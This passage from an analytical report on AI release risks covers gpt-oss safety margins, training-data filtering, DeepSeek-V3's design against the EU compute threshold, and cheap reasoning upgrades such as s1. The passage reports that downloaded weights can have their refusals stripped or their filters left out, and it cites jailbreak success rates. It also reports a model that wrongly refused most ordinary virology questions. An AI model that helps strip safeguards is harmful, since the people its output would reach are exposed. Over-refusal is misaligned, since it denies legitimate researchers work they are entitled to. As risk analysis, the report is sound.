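The published weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but people will find better ways to use them. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have made their altered model stronger, including larger training sets, better tools and further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. In *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests how far models could help design dangerous mutations, the combined risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 when models could use tools over several rounds, although some models got worse.

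A test of this kind therefore shows the least that a determined attacker could achieve. If somebody repeats it with better methods in two years and gets an alarming result, OpenAI cannot withdraw the model. A developer can allow for this only by leaving a margin and publishing a model only if its altered version is well below the dangerous level. OpenAI seems to have had a comfortable margin in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack unaided. The margin was narrower in biology, where the altered model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

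The comparison with other models also goes out of date, but in the opposite direction, because gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker can do as stronger open models appear. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that judging releases one at a time has a weakness, and advise developers to also consider a model's absolute danger.

### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge in cybersecurity than in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work but can also help an attacker. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive skills with defensive ones, and the two skills in each pair are often nearly the same.

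In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) made some progress by training a model with removable parts. They steered much of what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language into separate modules. Deleting a module removed about as much of the model's ability in that subject as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, and left its other abilities nearly intact. A developer could in principle publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model on its own servers.

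However, their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such text, which a model may do badly and still be able to hack. They also tried to restore the knowledge with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly a six-hundredth of what the *Deep Ignorance* team used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

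The gpt-oss test gives a reason to doubt that filtering would be enough. Most of the model's failures at hacking came from weaknesses in general ability. It managed its time badly, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Developers want to fix these weaknesses to help users who give models long tasks. If they succeed, the model will probably become better at hacking too, even if it was never trained on security manuals.

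Specialised facts would also be fairly easy to put back. *MiST* (2026) built training material for cybersecurity models partly from widely used catalogues of software flaws, attack techniques and defences. Detailed records of complex attacks on real systems are harder to obtain, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), so leaving those out of the training data might achieve more. But that paper also argues that defenders need AI systems with offensive skills, so filtering out the records would face the same objection Moussouris made to the new classifier on Fable 5. None of this work shows that a developer can train a model that programs very well but cannot learn to break into computers.

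### What to leave out, and who misses it

Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data and that a model could not easily infer from the rest. Technical facts about biological weapons fit this description fairly well. Filtering works poorly against general behaviour such as producing insults, which requires no specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite other teams whose models sometimes became easier to attack after filtering out toxic text, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

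Biologists and doctors are the people most likely to miss the filtered material. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, but their test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous questions. A virologist would notice any damage in those subjects first. Some of the questions counted as dangerous are about the viruses researchers use to carry genes into cells when developing gene therapies. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the models that lost medical knowledge also became somewhat worse at biology.

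Refusals can be even worse for these users. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used standard training to make a 14-billion-parameter model refuse dangerous biology questions, and it then refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. They reduced this to 33 by also teaching the model the dangerous answers and when to withhold them. Their method assumes a hosted model and would be a poor choice for open weights, because the dangerous answers remain in the model.

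Honest specialists who run a filtered open model can recover much of what they need by putting the relevant papers in the prompt or by fine-tuning. An attacker would use the same methods, but they work better for people who already know which papers matter. Filtering therefore inconveniences experts moderately and hinders beginners more, which is roughly what a developer would want, but it does much less to stop an expert with bad intentions. For hosted models, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one.

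Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that anyone who can remove information about biological threats from a model's training data can also remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Users of an open-weight model may never learn what is missing unless the developer publishes its filtering rules. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models but not the documents they removed, which seems a reasonable compromise.

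Developers also have practical reasons to hesitate before filtering dangerous material out of training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Some developers still filter mainly for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for particular dangers to future training.

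A filter also protects the public only if attackers can't get an equally capable model without one. Filtering is therefore most worthwhile for the first open-weight model that could give serious help with a biological weapon.

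## An efficient architecture published in full: DeepSeek-V3

An organisation with enough chips can train a model from scratch without filters or refusals. A more efficient design lets more organisations do so. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published such a design and a model that used it, DeepSeek-V3. Five months earlier, Kembery had listed highly efficient architectures among releases that may be irreversible.

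DeepSeek released V3's weights with *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model in enough detail for a competent team to build a very similar one. The report gives the sizes of the model's parts, the training schedule and the methods that kept 2,048 chips busy for nearly two months, but it describes the training text only in outline.

### Using a few parameters at a time

V3 is a transformer, like most language models, so it processes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's parameters. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token uses all of these parameters.

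In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 much smaller ones, called experts. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. The layer scores the other 256 for how well they suit the token and uses only the eight with the highest scores. If *u* is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token at that point, the output is

*u* + *S*(*u*) + *g*₁*F*₁(*u*) + … + *g*₈*F*₈(*u*),

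where *S* is the shared expert and *F*₁ to *F*₈ are the chosen ones. The weights *g*₁ to *g*₈ are proportional to the scores and add up to one. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so the name is a little misleading. Training determines what each one does.

This arrangement is a mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. DeepSeek didn't invent the idea, but according to its report, the design divides the experts more finely than older mixture-of-experts systems such as Google's GShard and sets some aside as shared experts.

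In such models, if a few experts get most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when choosing the eight. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this method raised the score on a set of programming problems from 40.2 with the usual penalty to 46.3, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about a point.

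### A smaller memory and coarser numbers

A model uses the earlier tokens in a text to produce each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores a key and a value for each earlier token. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value carries the token's information. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this store can become a bottleneck for long texts, and that earlier ways of shrinking it had made models perform worse.

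V3 runs 128 attention calculations side by side in each layer, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into 512 numbers, from which it can work out the keys and values when it needs them, and added 64 numbers that record the token's position. The total is 576, less than 2% of the original. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, each token takes up

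576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes.

That agrees with the 70 kilobytes per token given in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company. The paper gives 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. A text of 100,000 tokens would therefore need about 7 gigabytes on V3 and 52 on Llama. The saving matters mainly to people who run the model, because they can serve more users or longer texts on the same chips.

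DeepSeek also trained V3 with less precise numbers. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each number in the main calculations, but V3 used eight for most of them, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent at most 256 distinct values, so the software adjusts the scale to fit each group of numbers. One extreme number in a large group makes the scale too coarse for the others. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group its own scale, for example every 128 numbers in a token's representation. It also added up results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, in more precise formats. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

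Lower precision makes each operation faster but does not reduce the number of operations, so a regulator who counts operations will miss this part of the saving.

### V3 and the European threshold

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to calculate the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A mixture-of-experts model needs them only for the parameters it actually uses, so

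training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, its training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, 18 times as many as it did.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. V3 used about a third of that amount, while the dense version would have used six times the threshold. These duties began to apply in August 2025, after V3's release, but a later developer could avoid them by using the same design.

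Other estimates agree fairly well. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an analysis from outside the company, used standard formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴. None of these estimates is near the threshold. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens.

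The factor of 18 exaggerates the saving, because a dense model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would probably be better than V3. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a similar model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a better idea of the benefit of extra experts. Moonshot trained small models that each used eight experts per token but had different total numbers of experts. To reach the same prediction error, a model with 384 experts needed about 41% less computation than one with 64, so having six times as many experts cut computation by much less than a factor of six.

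Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison than a hypothetical dense V3. It took 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as V3. At 14.8 trillion tokens it would have needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base version did better than Llama on most subjects, scoring 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Llama did better on some others, including reading comprehension. The design accounts for only part of V3's advantage, because DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and programming in its training text.

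If those tests are roughly right, the threshold would cover Llama but miss a model that was better at most things. Kembery predicted this problem for small models, and V3 shows that it can also happen with a very large one. The AI Act partly accounts for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, but somebody has to notice the model first.

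### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reports that V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Of these, 2.664 million went to the main training, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 to turning it into an assistant. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $5.576 million.

The outside estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* was about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. It also concluded that the design follows the known scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, data, computation and performance. The low cost therefore has ordinary explanations, and DeepSeek's account of the final run is plausible.

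The cost of that run was only part of what DeepSeek spent. The company says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It covers only chip rental, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. If each of the 2,048 chips cost $30,000, for example, buying them would have cost $61 million, about 11 times the reported figure. V3 also learned from answers written by an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, and the total does not appear to include the cost of training that model.

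The technical report gives some idea of how much compute the experiments took. DeepSeek compared eight test models to justify its balancing method and another technique, which trains the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. By the formula above, those eight took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, equal to 11% of the compute for the final run. DeepSeek must also have tried things that did not work.

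A company that copies the design can skip much of this research. It still has to pay for chips, staff and its own final training run, but it already knows that the design works at full size. The $5.6 million is therefore a poor estimate of what DeepSeek spent on V3, but a somewhat better estimate of what a well-equipped company would spend on a similar model if it copied the design.

### Who built on the design

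Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, seven months after V3. Its report says that the architecture is similar to V3's and compares the two in a table. Both models have 61 layers, the same compressed attention, one shared expert and eight chosen experts per token. Moonshot increased the pool of experts to 384 and halved the number of attention calculations in each layer, because its experiments showed that doubling that number would reduce the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. For a text of 128,000 tokens, doubling it would also increase the computation needed to run the model by 83%.

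Moonshot therefore began with a published design and used its own experiments to improve it. The resulting model had over a trillion parameters, but used fewer per token than V3 and took slightly less computation to train.

*Kimi K2.5*, an online reference page about the January 2026 version, still describes the model's main part as similar to DeepSeek-V3. By July 2026, the series had moved further from that design. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its newest model, reports that only 24 of 93 layers used a version of DeepSeek's compressed attention, while the rest used Moonshot's own method. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. The newsletter article *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests.

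Moonshot also published improvements that other developers adopted. It trained K2 with the Muon optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights at each training step), which helps a model learn more from each token than the usual optimizer does but can make training unstable in large models. Moonshot addressed this by scaling down certain weights whenever the attention scores grew too large. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using this method in another large mixture-of-experts model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports adding it to Megatron Core, Nvidia's software library for training large models. Once a method is in a standard library, developers can use it without working out the details from a paper.

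DeepSeek's influence on the wider industry's convergence is harder to determine. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey, places DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same main line of development, with many small experts and only a few active at a time. The three models differ in how they balance the load and whether they have a shared expert. Developers who face the same costs may arrive at similar designs independently. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on another mixture-of-experts model, cites DeepSeek's papers, but a citation is weak evidence of copying. The evidence for K2 is much stronger because Moonshot named its source and listed the differences.

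### What DeepSeek changed in 2026

DeepSeek has since replaced much of V3's design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, that keep V3's small experts and shared expert but use a new form of attention. V3 stored a compressed entry for every token. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and use all the resulting entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs about a tenth of the attention memory of V3.2, an updated version of V3, and about a quarter of the computation for each new token.

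DeepSeek also adopted Muon, the optimizer Moonshot had used for K2, and dropped V3's limit on how many machines could process a single token.

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several layers now share the same stored attention data, which takes 890 bytes per token, about one seventy-ninth of V3's figure. Most of a user's prompt passes through only the first half of the layers, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating the answer. This suits AI agents, which often process long documents and computer output but write little. V4.1-Flash keeps the small experts from V3. DeepSeek says the model's base version has about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as V4-Pro's base version.

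| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
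| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last column uses the same formula for every model. The total for V4.1-Flash leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory, and the model's compute is estimated on the assumption that training used all 16 billion active parameters for every token.

The formula puts V4-Pro 3% below the European threshold of 10²⁵, but that margin is too small to tell whether the model exceeds it. The formula omits some of the attention computation and all training after the main run. For V3, Zhao and colleagues' count per token was about 13% higher than the formula gives, and a similar difference would put V4-Pro above the threshold. Kimi K3 would exceed it with about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. Efficient designs have therefore not kept their developers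 below the threshold indefinitely, because developers also use the saved compute to train bigger models.

### What the paper spread and what the weights spread

DeepSeek cannot withdraw V3's design, because thousands of people have read the paper and other companies have built its ideas into their models. Nobody can neutralise the design with a patch either, though better designs may make it obsolete.

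Outsiders can trace some uses of the design. Moonshot named its source, and anyone can inspect the structure of an open-weight model. But a company or government that trains a model privately need not disclose which design it used.

Kembery's claim about architectures holds up well on all three tests. But the paper alone doesn't give a reader a trained model. Training V3 would have taken about 40 years on a single server with eight of the same chips. A developer also needs trillions of tokens of good text and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training software and customised some of the chips' low-level instructions.

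Governments can still restrict chips, although a more efficient design weakens those restrictions. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of a leading chip that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections to comply with American export rules. Several of V3's methods reduce the traffic between machines or hide the delays it causes. A country with a limited supply of chips can use these methods to get more from the chips it has.

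The weights reached many more people. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete V3 could run on a server costing about $10,000 at almost 20 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Anyone who wanted V3's abilities in 2025 had no reason to train a copy, because they could download the model and, as with other open weights, remove its refusals for a little more money. A small criminal group could use the weights immediately but would have gained almost nothing from the paper.

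The paper may matter more than the weights to a large developer, because the training methods it describes help the developer build models stronger than the one released. A state or company that builds its own model also decides whether to include any safeguards.

DeepSeek could not have kept the whole design secret while releasing the weights, because users can't run a model without knowing how its parts fit together. Without the paper, Moonshot could still have found the number of experts and the form of compressed attention in the published files. It would have had more trouble working out how DeepSeek balanced the experts during training or made eight-bit arithmetic work.

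Withholding the paper in December 2024 would also have come late. V3's report says DeepSeek had already tested both the expert design and the compressed attention in V2, which it had described publicly in May. The V3 paper showed that they worked in a much larger model and added a better method of training it.

### The case for publishing

The most obvious benefit is lower cost. A hospital or small company that runs an open-weight model needs fewer chips if the model uses less memory and computation. Published designs can also help existing models. Two months after V3's release, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) proposed a way to fit DeepSeek's compressed attention to other transformer models.

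Fewer operations should also mean less energy for the same work. Zhao and colleagues compared computation rather than electricity use, so their comparison supports this only indirectly. Total energy use may still rise if people use models more because they are cheaper, or if developers respond by training larger ones.

Zhao and colleagues say that designing models and hardware together can help smaller teams compete, at a time when the largest companies train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this argument, and a team that can afford 2,048 chips is small only compared with its rivals. But Moonshot's experience is good evidence for the argument. Moonshot built on DeepSeek's design, improved it and published the improvements, and DeepSeek later adopted the same optimizer. Customers gained another strong supplier. People who worry about a race between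 AI companies will see these events as harmful, since every capable new competitor puts pressure on the others to move faster.

Publication also lets outsiders examine the work. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) studied how the compressed attention performs on different hardware, and other researchers could check whether the $5.6 million figure was believable. Regulators can estimate that V4-Pro is very close to the European threshold because DeepSeek published the model's active parameters and training tokens. When a developer keeps those numbers secret, regulators have to ask for them, and may not know that they should.

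## Published methods that make existing models more capable

DeepSeek-V3's design is useful only to organisations that can pay for a training run. Many more people can use a method that makes an existing model more capable, because they can apply it to a downloaded copy or, in some cases, to a hosted model. Such methods are capability keys in the strict sense, and they can make a model more dangerous after its developer has tested and released it.

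### Measuring what a method adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods known at the time and sorts them into five kinds. A developer can teach a model to use tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. A user can write a better prompt, for instance one that asks the model to reason step by step. A programmer can build software around the model, called scaffolding, that splits a job into parts and passes them between copies of the model. The model can produce many solutions, from which a program chooses one. A developer can also fine-tune the model on better data, including data another model has written.

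These methods help with different tasks, and ten extra points on a mathematics test are not the same as ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a higher score when somebody applies the method. If an ordinary model would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

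Toolformer is a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning added about 0.1%. On some tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to using more than 20 times the training compute. On translation there was no real improvement, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

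| Method | Kind | Gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS, a program that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that rates 100 solutions | Choosing a solution | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
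| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | Data | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

Kembery cites the paper for gains equal to 5 to 20 times more compute at under 1% of the cost. That is roughly right, but Davidson and colleagues found that most gains exceeded 5 times and some exceeded 20. The 1% figure also covers only the typical cost of fine-tuning, not the researchers' work or the extra computing for each answer.

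The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and sometimes had to draw a trend through two results. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and they assumed that it had taken ten times the compute to train. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffolding method, so they estimated its gain as

10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

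They call this figure very uncertain. A similar calculation for a mathematics model gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they admit that some of those estimates seem implausibly high.

A method can also show a large gain because extra training compute helps little on a particular task, rather than because the method helps a lot. Inventors tend to choose tests on which their methods do well. In some comparisons, the larger model had received too little training for its size, which made the method look better than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller. Their broader conclusion is much more reliable than any single number: a method that takes little compute can sometimes improve performance on a particular kind of task as much as ten or a hundred times more training compute would.

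### Alpaca's recipe

In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then had text-davinci-003, a stronger model hosted by OpenAI, write 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023).

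Five of Alpaca's developers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and included everyday tasks such as writing emails, so it is weak evidence that Alpaca could match the larger model on difficult tasks.

The team accepted that publishing the recipe would help some people with bad intentions, but expected it to prompt defensive work too. It then judged that releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk, because the recipe was so simple. That is sensible reasoning about marginal risk, but it means that the decision to publish the recipe largely settled whether to release the rest.

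On 21 March the researchers closed Alpaca's public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). They had not yet released the weights and were asking Meta whether they could. AI Business' *That Was Fast* noted that the data and the fine-tuning code stayed online.

Legal terms offered some protection. OpenAI prohibited customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use. These terms might have made a company worry about being sued, but somebody working privately with leaked weights had little reason to worry.

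### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned largely by trial and error, whereas Alpaca learned by imitation. OpenAI had already shown with its o1 models that a language model does better on hard problems if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, but it had not published its training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a working method in *DeepSeek-R1*.

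They began with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, before any training as an assistant, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a program could mark. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. Nobody marked the reasoning itself. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

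advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that four of the sixteen attempts are correct and score 1, while the other twelve are wrong and score 0, ignoring the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less like the wrong ones. If all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

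The model made about 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, although nobody had rewarded length, presumably because longer attempts succeeded more often. It also began checking its work and trying other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This first version, R1-Zero, produced answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started by training on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the trial-and-error training. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of trial and error. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant made from the same base model.

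DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's output, without repeating the trial-and-error training, and published them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on about 800,000 examples.

### A thousand examples

Other researchers soon got large gains from much less data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each. They selected 1,000 difficult, varied and well-presented examples and used only those to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in 2024.

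The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which costs $28 at $4 an hour. The $28 does not cover Gemini's answers or the experiments that led to the final selection of examples. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found a simple way to make the model think for longer. When it was about to stop reasoning, their software prevented it and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two *r*s in "raspberry", and after the interruption it reread the word and found three. The method raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The benefit levelled off after about six interruptions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

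| Model | Reasoning examples used | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500, competition mathematics (%) | GPQA Diamond, advanced science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before the upgrade | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1, with "Wait" | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

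Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are open models that other teams trained on the output of reasoning models. The scores for those two and for DeepSeek's model come from their own developers. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of one or two problems between models means little. On that test, s1 solved nine more problems than the original Qwen model. Luck is an unlikely explanation for s1's gains because it improved on all three tests.

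### New ability, or ability that was already there

Seven chip-hours is very little time to teach a model mathematics, so Qwen probably already had most of the necessary ability. The examples support this explanation, because only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked solutions were correct, and training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000. The examples seem to have taught the model to keep working and check its answers rather than new mathematics.

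Guo and colleagues take much the same view of R1, writing that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". V3's base version was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. It could therefore already generate plausible solutions, and R1's training then rewarded the good ones.

R1's training method also depends on the base model succeeding occasionally. If it solves a problem in 15% of attempts, the chance that at least one of sixteen is correct is

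1 − 0.85¹⁶ ≈ 0.93.

If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of attempts includes a success is about 0.016, so the model hardly ever gets a correct attempt to learn from. However, a model that improves on easier problems may start to solve harder ones and earn rewards for them. After enough training, it may solve problems that the base model would almost never have solved, and it would be a stretch to say that training merely brought out an existing ability.

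Muennighoff and colleagues also had the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer. Qwen still scored lower than s1. This doesn't prove that Qwen lacked the ability, because a correct answer given ten times loses to a wrong one given twenty times.

Which explanation is right makes little immediate difference to the risk of misuse, because either way people can do more with the model once the method is public. But it matters for predicting how far later methods can go. If such methods mostly bring out what a model has already learned, the base model limits what they can achieve.

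Factual knowledge seems to be one such limit. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on the AIME, but on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored only 30.1% to V3's 24.9%. It did worse than V3 on a Chinese version of that test. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models, with experiments that continued until March 2026. The researchers varied how long the models thought, in some cases by adding "Wait" up to 12 times, and concluded that longer thinking is not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. Longer reasoning may help a model apply facts it has learned, but it rarely supplies missing ones.

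### An old model and a new method

An evaluator who tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 2024 might have concluded that it was too weak at reasoning to be dangerous. In 2025, anyone with the s1 data could have doubled its AIME score for about $28 of computing, enough to beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's hosted reasoning model, which scored 44.6%. The evaluator's result would still have been accurate for the original model, but not for what people could do with its weights.

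A compute threshold would not have caught the change. Even if each of the 16 chips had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for the full 26 minutes, the total would have been about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/400,000 of the European threshold.

Davidson and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2023. They advised developers to test models with the best enhancements available, as OpenAI later tried to do with gpt-oss, and to leave a safety margin. Anthropic was already leaving such a margin that year by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and considering a danger threshold met once the model passed half of the tasks.

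It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Multiplying the gains in the first table gives

20 × 9 × 10 × 26 × 10 = 468,000,

but nobody should expect one model to improve as if it had received 468,000 times the training compute. The methods help with different tasks, and several methods that help with the same task probably overlap. Davidson and colleagues found too little evidence to say how quickly the combined benefit diminishes or whether it has a ceiling.

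Guo and colleagues warn that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. This is plausible, but a rise in scores on AIME, a mathematics exam, does not measure how much more harm a model could do.

There is better evidence that R1 was less safe than V3 in other respects. In a revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues report testing both models on 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime, discrimination and physical harm. V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of them and R1 to 25.2%. With jailbreaks added, the figures rose to 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. A separate filter reduced R1's figure under jailbreaks to 4.3%, but people who run the downloaded weights can leave it out. DeepSeek trained the two models differently in several ways, so these tests do not show that learning to reason caused the whole difference. They do suggest that developers should repeat safety tests,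 as well as tests of ability, after training a model to reason.

### What limits an upgrade

A lack of knowledge also limited s1. The method raised Qwen's score above o1-preview's in competition mathematics, but Qwen still scored well below o1-preview on advanced science questions (59.6% against 73.3%). A model trained without material on dangerous biology, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, would have even less knowledge to reason from.

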